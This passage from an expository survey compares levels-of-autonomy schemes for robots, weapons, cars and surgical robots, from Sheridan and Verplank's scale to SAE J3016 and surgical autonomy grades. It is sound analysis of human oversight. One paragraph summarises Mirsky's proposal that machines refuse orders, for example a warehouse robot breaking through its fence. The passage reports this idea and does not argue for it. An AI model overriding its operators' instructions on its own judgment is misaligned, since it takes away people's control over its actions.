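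The scale also mixes who decides with what the person is told, which a designer could vary separately. Up to level 6, the steps mostly change the person's part in the decision. From 7 to 9 the computer always decides, and the steps differ only in what the person learns about it. A robot that acts alone and reports what it does is at level 7 whether it sends live video of everything or a single line of text, and one that waits for approval every time is at level 5 whether or not it keeps a record.

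Some arrangements don't fit any level of the scale. In Waymo's remote assistance, for example, a person makes a suggestion and the computer may or may not follow it, which is level 4 with the roles reversed.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called the single scale "mind-limiting" and proposed grading automation and human control separately, with the aim of achieving high levels of both. For example, a robot could plan and drive its own route while showing the technician the plan and obeying a stop button throughout.

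The most practical difficulty is that the scale gives only one level to a machine that does many things. A bomb-disposal robot may pick its own path to a place the technician has chosen, run a stored arm movement when told to, and let the technician decide whether to cut a wire. Each of these functions would get a different level. Even a single function can get two levels, depending on what counts as one action. A robot that sets off on a 60-metre drive without asking is at level 7 if the whole drive is one action, but at level 6 if each metre is an action and the technician has a stop button.

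Tsamados and colleagues collect researchers' other complaints about the scale: little experimental evidence supports it, it leaves out moral responsibility, and it does not deal with machines that change level while they work.

### Ranking capability instead of authority

Some later military scales kept the ten steps but changed what they measured. The US Air Force's autonomous control levels, which the Pentagon included in its drone roadmaps in the 2000s, rank what an aircraft can do, regardless of whether it needs anyone's approval to do it. They start with a remotely guided aircraft, move up through aircraft that adapt to faults, replan their own routes and coordinate as a group, and end with a fully autonomous swarm.

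A machine can therefore be high on one scale and low on the other. A swarm that could plan a whole attack but needed an officer's approval to carry it out would be near the top of the Air Force's scale and at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's. A landmine can't plan anything, so it would be at the bottom of the Air Force's scale, if anywhere. But once armed, it explodes without anyone's approval and without notifying anyone, which puts it near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

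An air force has good reason to want a more capable aircraft, so it treats the next step on a capability ladder as a goal. It has no such reason to move up Sheridan's scale, toward an aircraft that ignores its operator. People nevertheless confuse the two kinds of ladder. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles* (2020) describes the top of Sheridan's scale as a "fully intelligent entity", although the 1978 levels don't mention intelligence.

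### The case for abandoning levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board, recommended abandoning levels of autonomy. It reviewed many studies of levels that the Department of Defense had funded and judged them "not particularly helpful" for design.

The board mainly blamed how people had used Sheridan's work. It understood his levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment. Military planners had turned them into roadmaps, with each level a milestone harder to reach than the one before. They also assumed that a vehicle would stay at one level for a whole mission. But a mission involves many functions, often running at the same time, and people and computers divide the work differently for each, so a vehicle can be at several levels at once.

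According to the board, this mistake led to worse machines because engineers concentrated on the functions that a level required and neglected the displays and controls that let operators see what the machine was doing. The machines then coped badly with unforeseen conditions and needed extra staff to compensate. The board also thought that talk of levels added to commanders' fears of machines beyond anyone's control, and that the armed services were wasting time and money on competing definitions. Scharre noticed that the levels used by different writers and speakers "rarely agree".

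It is hard to say how much of the damage came from the levels, because the board also blamed the rush to get unmanned machines into combat without enough training or support. But the board argues convincingly that a higher number doesn't necessarily mean progress.

The board proposed that designers instead examine each machine in three ways. First, they should consider what the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander each have to decide, and which of those decisions a computer could share. Second, they should consider how the division of work changes during a mission. A bomb-disposal robot might drive itself to the package, leave the disposal to the technician and then drive itself back. Third, they should make the trade-offs explicit. For example, software that gives the best results in expected conditions may fail badly in unexpected ones.

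This framework is more informative than a single number, but designers who use it must still describe how a person and a computer share each function. "The robot proposes a route and waits for approval" is a clear description, and it matches level 5. The board's criticism therefore applies much less to the levels as a vocabulary, which is how the board thought Sheridan had meant them.

A shared scale also helps designers compare options and see which ones nobody has tried. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) treats levels as variants of one design that differ in which actions the automation may take. Engineers could likewise build two otherwise identical bomb-disposal robots, one that waits for approval and one that does not, and measure how much time the second saves and how many more mistakes it makes. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics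 in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) used the ten levels to sort software that helps people analyse data. It found only five of them in use, the highest being software that acts by itself and then informs the user.

An autonomy level can also be one measure among several. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates the risk of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, partly on a five-level scale of autonomy. It also scores factors that such a scale omits, including whether anyone can undo an action and how many people it could harm.

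Sheridan claimed less for the scale than some of its users did. When critics complained that it didn't tell designers which level to choose, he replied in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that such guidance "was never intended in the original paper". EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes his doubt that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science. He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". In 2000 he, Parasuraman and Wickens made the scale more precise by dividing a task into four stages, from gathering information to carrying out an action, so that a machine could have a different level at each.

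## Grading each stage of a task and its surroundings

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced a single level of automation for the whole task with separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Other schemes also grade the job and the surroundings, because a robot that can work alone in an empty corridor may be unable to do so on rubble.

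### Four stages, four levels

Gathering information means aiming sensors and sorting what they pick up. At a low level, a robot points its camera where the technician tells it to. At a middle level, its software highlights certain objects in the picture. At a high level, the software shows the technician only what it rates as relevant. This filtering leaves the technician less to look at, but they can't question the software's decision to remove something they never saw.

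Analysis means working out what the data imply. A simple aid extends a trend, as Verplank's display did to predict an undersea vehicle's movement. A more automated aid combines many readings into a single result, such as an estimate that a package is 80 percent likely to contain explosives.

Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale mostly concerns the choice of an action. Carrying out the action is a separate stage, which Parasuraman and colleagues illustrated with a photocopier. A machine that also sorts, collates and staples the pages is more automated at this stage than one that only copies them, although neither decides anything. Brooks's nut-removing arm, too, was highly automated only at this stage.

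To use the model, a designer proposes a level for each stage and then considers what it would do to the person. Parasuraman and colleagues named four effects to check:

- mental workload
- situation awareness, which is the person's grasp of what is going on
- complacency, where the person trusts the machine too much to check it
- loss of skill through lack of practice

The designer then considers how reliable the automation is, how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, and how easily the parts fit together. If the proposed level does badly, the designer changes it and checks again.

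Suppose a designer wants software to mark suspicious objects in a bomb-disposal robot's video. The marks reduce the technician's workload. But a technician who relies on them may stop searching the rest of the picture, and after a year may be worse at spotting a wire without help. If the software misses one device in fifty, the technician may miss it too. The designer might keep the marks but leave the whole picture visible, and have technicians practise regularly with the software switched off.

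For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues favoured high automation in gathering and analysing information, provided it was reliable, but high automation of decisions only where little was at risk. They made an exception for emergencies that leave a person no time to act. For example, when a combat aircraft is about to hit the ground, an automatic system can take the controls and pull up.

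The model was meant to provide "an objective basis" for choosing levels, but that description seems too strong. A designer can use the criteria to decide what to examine, but they often conflict, and the model provides no way to weigh a lighter workload against a greater risk of complacency. The line between analysis and decision is also blurred. A program that ranks packages by danger is only analysing them, but if the technician always deals with the most highly ranked one first, the program has in effect made the choice.

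### Two drones with the same average

Averaging the four levels would bring back the problem they were meant to solve. In an invented example, two armed drones each get a score from 1 to 10 for every stage, where 1 means a person does nearly everything and 10 means the machine does. The scores for choosing an action match the ten-step scale.

| Stage | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 7 | 3 |
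| Analysing it | 9 | 2 |
| Choosing an action | 3 | 6 |
| Carrying it out | 1 | 9 |
| **Average** | **5** | **5** |

Drone A scans a wide area, identifies the vehicles in it and recommends one to attack. A person chooses the target, flies the drone to it and fires. Drone B's operator has to point its camera, and its software can barely tell a tank from a tractor. But once the software selects a target, the drone notifies its operator and attacks unless they object in time.

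A level 5 machine on the ten-step scale waits for approval, and neither drone works that way. If both operators look away for a minute, drone B may destroy a tractor, while drone A will not attack anything.

The average can also hide an improvement. Suppose the manufacturer changes drone B to wait for approval, which lowers its score for choosing an action from 6 to 5, and fits a better camera, which raises its score for gathering information from 3 to 4. The average is still 5, although the drone can no longer attack while its operator is silent.

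Other ways of reducing the scores to one number do little better. Taking the highest score gives 9 for both drones, and taking the lowest gives 1 for drone A and 2 for drone B. Giving some stages more weight separates the drones, but which one scores higher depends on the weights chosen. Drone A scores 5.8 and drone B 4.4 if analysis counts double, but they score 4.2 and 5.8 if carrying out the attack counts double instead.

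The separate scores are more useful because they show what to test. For drone B, testers would measure how often the software picks the wrong target and whether the operator has time to stop the attack. Drone A's operator may also fire at a tractor that the software has labelled as a tank, so testers would need to know how often the software mislabels objects and whether operators notice. Ukraine's Avengers video-analysis system raises the same concern.

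### Ten arrangements for robots

Parasuraman and colleagues wrote about automation in general, with air traffic control as their main example. Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) adapted the idea to robots in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*. They divided a task into sensing, planning and acting, and identified ten arrangements based on whether the person, the robot or both did each part.

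| Arrangement | How the person and the robot divide the work |
|---|---|
| Manual | The person does everything |
| Teleoperation | The person plans and controls the robot, which helps with some actions, such as gripping |
| Assisted teleoperation | The person controls the robot, but it steps in when necessary, for example to avoid a collision |
| Batch processing | The person sets the goal and the plan, and the robot carries them out |
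| Decision support | Both propose plans, the person chooses one, and the robot carries it out |
| Shared control, human initiative | The robot does the task, and the person steps in if it has trouble |
| Shared control, robot initiative | The robot does the task and asks for help if it has trouble |
| Executive control | The person gives a general goal, and the robot does the rest |
| Supervisory control | The robot does the whole task while a person watches and can override it |
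| Full autonomy | The robot does the whole task without a person |

A typical bomb-disposal robot falls under teleoperation. A driverless taxi falls under executive control for most of its journey, since the passenger only gives a destination. When it sends a remote assistant a question about a blocked road, it comes close to shared control with robot initiative, which the ten-step scale doesn't include.

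Decision support and the two kinds of shared control divide sensing, planning and acting in the same way. They differ in who chooses the plan, or in who makes contact when something goes wrong. Who makes contact matters to anyone supervising several robots, because a robot that asks for help needs less watching than one whose supervisor has to notice the problem.

Beer, Fisk and Rogers also set out steps for choosing an arrangement. The designer starts with the task and considers how serious an error would be, who would answer for it, and how complicated and changeable the surroundings are. The designer next decides which parts of the task the robot should do and to what extent it can do them, and then picks one of the ten arrangements. Finally, the designer examines how the arrangement would affect people, including their trust, workload and willingness to use the robot, and revises the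 choice if necessary.

The same robot in the same house can be given different levels of autonomy for different tasks. A household robot might pick up socks and also fetch its owner's medicine. It can tidy by itself because a sock in the wrong drawer harms nobody. The wrong pills could kill, and a pharmacist or relative may have to answer for the mistake. The designer might therefore let the robot bring the box but require a person to check the label.

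Kim and colleagues treat this taxonomy as another one-dimensional scale of how little a person takes part. That description fits the final list, which runs from manual control to full autonomy, better than it fits the steps before it, where the task and surroundings both affect the choice of level. The final grade doesn't reflect those considerations, so a robot that crosses an empty warehouse alone and one that crosses a busy hospital alone can both earn "full autonomy".

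### Adding the job and its surroundings

Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, described a robot along three axes: the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment, and its independence from people. They used a washing machine to explain why a grade should cover more than independence. The machine needs nobody during a wash, but few engineers would call it highly autonomous. Their framework came out of workshops that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, began holding in 2003.

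To grade **independence**, assessors measure how much of the mission a person spends intervening and how much of the plan people prepared beforehand. They also consider the kind of orders the operator gives, from moving individual motors to assigning a whole mission. On the framework's reference scale of 0 to 10, a person is busy with the robot 66 to 95 percent of the time at level 1, 36 to 65 percent at level 4, 6 to 35 percent at level 7, and close to zero at level 10.

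**Mission complexity** depends on factors such as how many subtasks there are, how many robots have to cooperate, and how much the robot must replan along the way. Identifying one person in a large city is complex even for a single robot, because it requires a lot of knowledge.

For **environmental difficulty**, the group proposed dividing the number of moves open to a robot by the number that would work. On a flat field, every direction works, so the ratio is 1. If a robot in rubble can move in eight directions and only two work, the ratio is 4. If none work, the ratio is infinite. The ratio doesn't measure how hard the workable moves are. A railway track and a tunnel through rubble may each offer one way forward and score the same, so the group added grades for how tightly the robot fits. A bridge only 5 percent wider than the robot counts as highly restrictive.

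The grades could help people match a robot to a job. Huang and colleagues suggested that a mission's risk rises with the gap, on any axis, between what the mission demands and what the robot can do. A rescue team could grade a collapsed building and send only robots certified for that difficulty. A bomb squad could grade an operation to decide how closely people should be involved.

The ALFUS definition of an unmanned system includes unattended munitions but excludes missiles, rockets and artillery. A loitering munition searches like a drone and ends its flight like a missile, so people could argue about whether ALFUS applies to it.

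### How ALFUS combines the scores

RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* explains that ALFUS is a way of combining the results of several tests rather than a test itself. Assessors first choose the measures that matter for the mission. They break the mission into smaller and smaller tasks, score the smallest ones, and average the scores up to the whole mission. They do this separately for each axis.

Huang and colleagues illustrated the arithmetic with a route-scouting mission. One of its small tasks, moving to a position at a safe distance, scores 6 on one measure of mission complexity and 8 on another. The measures have weights of 1 and 1.2, so the combined score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8.

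This calculation is flawed because it divides by the number of measures. With these weights, two perfect scores of 10 would combine to 11 on a scale that ends at 10. A weighted average normally divides by the sum of the weights, here 2.2, which would give about 7.1. The group had not decided whether weights should add up to a fixed total. In this example, the group also broke its own rule to use only weights of 0 and 1 until it wrote proper guidelines.

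An average may be the wrong method even with correct weights. A robot that perceives its surroundings badly can't carry out sophisticated tactics, however good its planning software is. Huang and colleagues recommended using the lower of the two scores in such cases. This makes sense for judging whether a robot can do a job, where one weak ability can make the others useless. It works less well for judging how far a person controls a weapon, because a drone with a poor camera can still attack without approval.

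The group also considered adding up the scores on the three axes. A robot that scores 2 for mission, 5 for environment and 8 for independence does a simple job nearly alone. Its total is 15, the same as for a robot that scores 7, 2 and 6 and does a complicated job in easy surroundings, or one that scores 5 on every axis. The members left open whether such a total meant anything, and mostly agreed that a single index would be too simple.

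The measure of independence has a weakness that matters more for weapons than for other robots. Suppose a loitering munition flies for six hours and its operator spends two minutes deciding whether to approve an attack. The operator is involved for about 0.6 percent of the flight, which suggests a level near 10. But the same scale places a machine whose operator approves its decisions at level 4. Averaging the two gives 7, which fits neither the flight without help nor the decision that determines whether someone dies.

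### Schemes for humanoid and general-purpose robots

A humanoid robot has a body roughly like a person's, and manufacturers hope to use it for many jobs. Its autonomy is therefore harder to grade than that of a car or a vacuum cleaner, because no single function represents everything the machine does. Several Chinese institutions have written standards to address this problem.

Tongji University's *How Pudong Can Further Strengthen the Standardized Layout of Humanoid Robots* (2025) reported in January that a robotics centre in Shanghai had released two guidelines with leading companies and institutions. One grades the uses of humanoid robots, and the other grades embodied intelligence (AI that controls a physical body). In May, the China Institute of Electronics released a standard for grading the intelligence of humanoid robots. China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard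 released* (2025) called it the world's first, although the Shanghai guidelines came out earlier.

The institute's standard has five levels, L1 to L5, 22 main indicators, a safety baseline and four dimensions: perception and cognition, decision-making and learning, execution and performance, and collaboration and interaction. The first dimension covers roughly what Parasuraman and colleagues divided into gathering and analysing information, and the next two resemble their stages of choosing and carrying out an action. The standard adds the fourth, which covers communication with people and other robots.

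But the institute grades how well a robot does these things, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues graded how much of them a person still does. The standard is therefore closer to the US Air Force's ladder of aircraft capability than to the ten-step scale. Its similarity to car levels could also cause confusion. China Daily reports that the standard borrows from the grading of automated driving, but an owner can't learn when to take over from a humanoid's L3 grade for intelligence.

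Companies are supposed to use the standard to design robots, compare them and declare their capabilities. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which led the work, develops humanoid robots, so it knows the technology well but also has an interest in which abilities earn a high grade. Buyers would therefore have good reason to want independent tests.

Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-led standard fills global void in robot vision evaluation* (2025) describes a narrower Chinese national standard, GB/T 45579-2025, that grades only a robot's vision. Vision is much easier to measure than "cognition" because a tester can show robots the same objects and count their mistakes. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025) reports that work had also begun on national requirements for perception, decision-making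 and planning, motion control, and carrying out tasks.

By 2026 there were enough of these projects to need organising. In February, a technical committee under China's industry ministry released a framework for all the country's humanoid standards. It has six parts, and 120 institutions, companies and users helped to write it, according to Tang's *China Releases Its First Humanoid Robot Standard System* (2026). SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* adds that a first list of 52 standards came with it. The framework organises standards but doesn't grade robots.

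Some of the newest proposals are for particular workplaces. *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the ministry asked for comments on plans that included requirements for humanoids in electrical substations and home appliance factories. This is a practical way to do what ALFUS attempted, because when the standard specifies the place and the job, testers don't have to express a substation's difficulty as a number before testing a robot there.

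*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) returns to a single scale, extending the levels for cars to software agents and robots of every kind. A factory arm that repeats fixed movements is at L0, and a robot vacuum cleaner that needs occasional help is at L2. A surgical robot that stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if it bleeds unexpectedly is at L3. At L5, the machine manages everything without oversight, and Mirsky's example is a system that runs a farm's planting, irrigation and harvest.

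Mirsky is mainly interested in when a machine should refuse an order, as a guide dog refuses to lead its owner in front of a car. At L2, a robot might ignore a dangerous instruction. At L4, a warehouse robot might break through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. None of the other schemes deals with refusal properly, since a robot can need approval for every action and still be able to refuse one. Mirsky's levels also show how quickly a single scale becomes hard to apply consistently. Mirsky puts grammar checkers at L1 because they change nothing without the user's approval, then notes that many now correct text without that approval and still calls them L1.

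### What the extra detail costs

More detailed schemes are harder to apply because someone has to measure each part. After 17 workshops, the ALFUS group still listed a scale for its main measure of environmental difficulty as "to be defined". It wanted to include the operator's mental workload, but couldn't decide whether to measure it by the number of screens, the number of mouse clicks or the time an operator could safely look away. The group said that grading a robot for every mission in every environment would take "an enormous amount of effort". The axes also overlap. A wall in a robot's path is part of the environment, and getting past it is part of the mission, so assessors could count the same difficulty twice.

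It is also unclear whether scores for different machines are comparable. Huang and colleagues discussed whether an ant and a robot that both need no operator have the same level of autonomy. They might on the independence axis, although their tasks and surroundings have little in common. Whether a large or a small ground robot faces the harder environment depends on the route. The large one can cross a ditch that stops the small one, but the small one can use a bridge too narrow for the large one.

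People also have trouble remembering and explaining so many categories. The military users who helped with ALFUS wanted a detailed tool for engineers and a simple version for decision-makers, so the group had to work on both. Specialists can confuse the schemes too. Mirsky's summary of Beer, Fisk and Rogers lists ten levels that actually come from earlier work by Endsley and Kaber. The two schemes have several similar names, and both run from manual control to full automation.

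Writing such a scheme into law is even harder. On a single scale, legislators can ban machines above a certain level by naming one number. With ten levels at each of four stages, there are 10,000 combinations, and legislators would have to specify which ones to forbid. If they used an average instead, a manufacturer could offset a dangerous level at one stage by lowering the level at another, as in the example of the two invented drones.

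A law can avoid the arithmetic by regulating one stage, for example by requiring a person to approve every attack. That rule is short, and an inspector can check whether the weapon waits for approval. It would ban drone B but allow drone A, even if drone A regularly mistook tractors for tanks, so the law would need a separate rule on accuracy. Investigators would also need a record of how the machine was operating during an attack, because the grade in the manual may not have applied at the time.

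## Grading who must take over in cars and surgical robots

The scale for cars covers only driving, and each level specifies what the person in the car still has to do. Engineers usually call it by its number, J3016. The current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), although ISO has marked its equivalent version of the same title for revision. Researchers later adapted the idea to surgical robots. In both fields a machine's mistake can kill someone, so it matters who has to take over when the machine can't handle a situation.

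### Three questions about a car

In this scale, driving means handling the car in traffic, which includes steering, accelerating, braking, signalling, planning manoeuvres, and noticing and responding to obstacles and other road users. It doesn't include choosing the destination, so a passenger who tells a taxi where to go isn't driving it.

A car's level of automation depends on who steers, controls the speed and watches the road. It also depends on the **fallback**, which is what happens, and who must act, when the automation fails or reaches its limits. The third factor is the **operational design domain**, the conditions, such as roads, weather and speed, in which the automation is designed to work.

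| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | The system does one, the driver the other | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | A person, when the system asks | Set conditions |
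| 4: High automation | System | System | System | Set conditions |
| 5: Full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a competent person could drive |

The level applies to the feature in use, not to the car. The same car might be at level 2 on a motorway, level 0 in a village and level 4 while it parks itself in a suitable garage. Automatic emergency braking has no level, because it acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role.

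A level also describes the role the designers gave the driver, whatever the driver does. Someone who reads messages while cruise control is on is still the driver. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the person behind the wheel was looking away from the road but was still the driver.

### The duty that moves at level 3

Suppose a lorry has dropped a ladder on the motorway. A level 2 car is steering itself and keeping its distance from the car in front, but its software may not recognise the ladder. The driver has to notice the ladder without any warning and steer round it, and a driver who is looking at a phone could miss it.

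At level 3, the system must notice the ladder, and it might steer round it by itself. If it can't, it must ask the person to take over, and it must keep driving for at least several seconds while they do. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 140 metres in five seconds. Experimenters have tested whether people can take over safely that quickly.

The two cars may have behaved identically until the ladder appeared, but only the level 2 driver had a duty to watch the road. A level 2 driver is on the loop throughout, while at level 3 nobody has to be until the system issues a takeover request. The level 3 driver still can't go to sleep, because they must be ready to respond to that request. They are also expected to react to an obvious fault that they can feel for themselves, such as a burst tyre.

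At level 4, the system has to deal with the ladder or bring the car to what J3016 calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. It may prompt someone in the driver's seat to take over, but it can't depend on them doing so. Designers may prevent passengers from taking over if that would make a crash less likely.

Some level 3 cars can also stop by themselves. A car might pull onto the hard shoulder if there is one, or stop in its lane if the person ignores a request to take over. Neither ability makes it a level 4 car, because a level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition whenever it needs to, even where the road has no convenient place to stop.

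Drivers can easily miss this distinction. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, cite a survey taken before the first level 3 car went on sale in Europe, in which 92 percent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. Other research they review found that drivers felt less responsible for driving safely when a system's name included "auto" or "automatic" instead of "assist". Some of the newest level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and some can change lanes without the driver prompting them, so they may feel like level 3 even though the driver still has to watch.

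Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute has proposed a simpler vocabulary for the public. In "assisted" mode the driver remains responsible, in "automated" mode the driver must take over on request, and in "autonomous" mode the driver has no part in driving. This omits much of the detail in J3016 but keeps what a driver most needs to know. Another project, MEDIATOR, grouped levels 3 and 4 together, which seems a worse simplification because it hides whether anyone has to be ready to drive.

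### Why level 4 isn't always better than level 2

J3016 describes its levels as "nominal rather than ordinal", meaning that they name different arrangements rather than rank them. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues point out that people rank them anyway. The numbering makes this easy to do, and the system does have more to do at each step from 0 to 5.

But a level 4 taxi may work only in certain parts of a city. It can't take a passenger to a mountain village outside its operational design domain. An ordinary level 2 car is more useful for that trip, because its driver can take full control wherever the automation doesn't work.

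A system that drives slowly round a car park looking for a space can get the same level 4 as one that carries passengers through a busy city, because both provide their own fallback. J3016 leaves the manufacturer to describe the surroundings in words, whereas ALFUS scores them. J3016's method is easier to apply, but "level 4" alone conveys little about what a vehicle can do.

A level also does not measure how well the system drives. A level 4 taxi that crashed every week would still be level 4 if its designers had given it the whole driving task and the fallback. Judging whether it drives safely enough for that role requires data from the road.

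### What the driverless taxis have shown

Driverless taxis such as Waymo's fit level 4. The joint SAE and ISO text gives the example of a vehicle that develops a fault in a city centre, turns on its hazard lights, parks at the side of the road and calls for help. Waymo's use of remote assistants doesn't lower the level, because the text treats remote assistance as part of managing a fleet. The car must still be able to come to a safe stop if no assistant responds.

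Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By March 2026, its fleet of about 3,000 cars was driving more than 4 million miles a week, or roughly 190 miles per car per day.

Waymo (2026) compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas over more than 220 million driverless miles, through March 2026. Its cars had 94 percent fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 82 percent fewer that caused any reported injury, regardless of who was at fault. According to Alvarez (2026), the first figure amounts to 45 fewer serious crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about three where human drivers would have had about 48.

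A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. An earlier study of 56 million miles found a similar reduction, with 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries. The evidence is weaker for deaths alone. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers might have caused only two or three over the whole distance, too few for a precise comparison.

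The figures also apply only to the places where the taxis drive. Quartz (2026) noted that they travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's published mileage by city shows that about 90 percent of the driving took place in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, where drivers seldom meet snow. The figures are good grounds for trusting the taxis in those cities, but they are little help in predicting how the same software would handle a blizzard in Minneapolis.

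### Levels for surgical robots

Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots in 2017. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) traces this way of grading surgical robots to the levels for automated vehicles. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) defines the surgeon's part at each level in more detail, then grades the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023.

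| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Robots cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | There is no robot | Everything | Not counted |
| 1: Robot assistance | Follows, steadies or guides the surgeon's movements | Controls every movement | 42 |
| 2: Task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action | Selects the task and supplies the settings | 4 |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for the particular patient and carries out the approved one | Chooses or revises a plan and approves it | 3 |
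| 4: High-level autonomy | Selects the best plan, carries it out and makes small changes on the way | Approves the plan and supervises | 0 |
| 5: Full autonomy | Plans and performs the whole operation | Nothing, but may step in | 0 |

In a car, the step from level 2 to level 3 relieves the driver of watching the road. In surgery, it gives the robot a share in the planning, but the surgeon still has to approve the plan and usually watches the robot carry it out. A surgeon who must watch a level 3 robot throughout has a duty closer to that of a level 2 driver.

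Lee and colleagues also graded each robot by its highest ability, whereas a car's level depends on which feature is on. A robot can get level 3 for cutting the bone in a knee operation, even if a surgeon opens the knee and closes the wound by hand. A hospital that knows only the level can't tell how much of the operation the robot does.

### The robots in hospitals

Lee and colleagues searched 37,981 records to find the 49 robots in their count. Most were like the da Vinci, which has several arms that copy the movements a surgeon makes at a console. The three at level 3 were much more specialised. TSolution One mills bone for hip and knee replacements, iSR'obot Mona Lisa positions needles for prostate biopsies, and ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplants.

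The same level therefore covers a hair transplant and a knee replacement, which carry very different risks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure and that a level of autonomy doesn't fully reflect it. They also found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots, though those 19 included all three robots at level 3.

Specialists disagree about the grades. A 2026 review, *Surgery 4.0*, puts bone-milling robots and laser eye surgery at level 4, because the machine does the cutting while the surgeon supervises. This seems too high by Lee and colleagues' definitions. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser follows a programmed sequence, which sounds like level 2. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial robots at level 0, while Lee and colleagues put them at level 1. The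 FDA's terminology is closer to the lower grade. Since 2015 the agency has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to emphasise that a surgeon controls them directly.

Companies have moved toward more automation since the 2024 count. In March 2025, the FDA cleared mBôs, a robot from Monogram Technologies that helps replace knees. Zimmer Biomet (2025), which bought Monogram, describes the cleared version as semi-autonomous. In July 2025, a more automated version operated on a patient in Ahmedabad, India, at the start of a trial planned to cover 102 knee replacements. According to MedTech Dive, the company described the operation as the first fully autonomous knee replacement with a robotic saw. The mention of a saw is needed because TSolution One was already milling bone automatically. MedTech Dive later reported that Zimmer Biomet plans to launch the more automated version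 in late 2027 or early 2028.

Elsewhere the company calls this version "surgeon-guided fully autonomous". That phrase is contradictory on the surgical scale, where a fully autonomous robot is level 5 and needs no guidance. If a surgeon approves the plan and the robot then makes the cuts, the robot belongs at level 3 or 4.

Other new features add no autonomy. In September 2026 the maker of the da Vinci announced European clearance for force feedback on its latest model. This feature lets surgeons feel how hard the instruments are pressing, which is level 1 assistance. The title of Nordqvist (2026), *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, accurately describes hospital practice.

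### Clipping and cutting without a surgeon

Surgical robots in laboratories are far more autonomous than those in hospitals. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a da Vinci robot at Johns Hopkins University perform part of a gallbladder removal on pig organs. The robot had to close off two tubes with clips and cut them, which took 17 steps.

The software has two parts. Every three seconds, the first part processes recent camera images and produces an instruction in plain English, such as an order to grab the gallbladder. The second part turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. If the first part detects a mistake, it produces a correction instead, such as an order to move the left gripper closer.

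To train the software, the team recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders, according to their *SRT-H* project page. Some demonstrations began with a deliberate mistake, such as a missed grip, and showed how to recover from it. Recovery matters because errors accumulate over a long procedure. A robot with a 99 percent chance of getting each step right, but no ability to correct itself, would complete all 17 steps only about 84 percent of the time.

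The team then tried the robot on eight gallbladders it had not seen in training, and it completed every step on all of them. It made mistakes but corrected them itself. In one case it was about to put a clip across both tubes, and the first part of the software redirected it to one. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains that no surgeon intervened, although people loaded new clips and swapped the tools when the robot paused. The article also describes a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, in which the robot moved more smoothly but took about 41 percent longer.

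Eight successes in a row show that a robot can do this work, but not how often it would fail. A robot that failed one time in five would still have about a one-in-six chance of completing eight operations without a failure. The organs were also easier to work on than those in a living patient because they didn't bleed or move with breathing, though the team used red dye to imitate blood in one demonstration.

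Axel Krieger, who led the research, compared the robot to a self-driving car that can "navigate any road, in any condition", GDN Online reported. Such a car would be level 5 under J3016. But the robot did only one part of one operation, on organs outside the body. In J3016's terms, that is a narrow operational design domain, and a robot that handles everything within it is more like a level 4 taxi. The robot is also hard to place on the surgical scale. No surgeon approved its plan, which suggests level 5, but level 5 also requires the robot to manage the whole operation.

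### Live animals and hidden tumours

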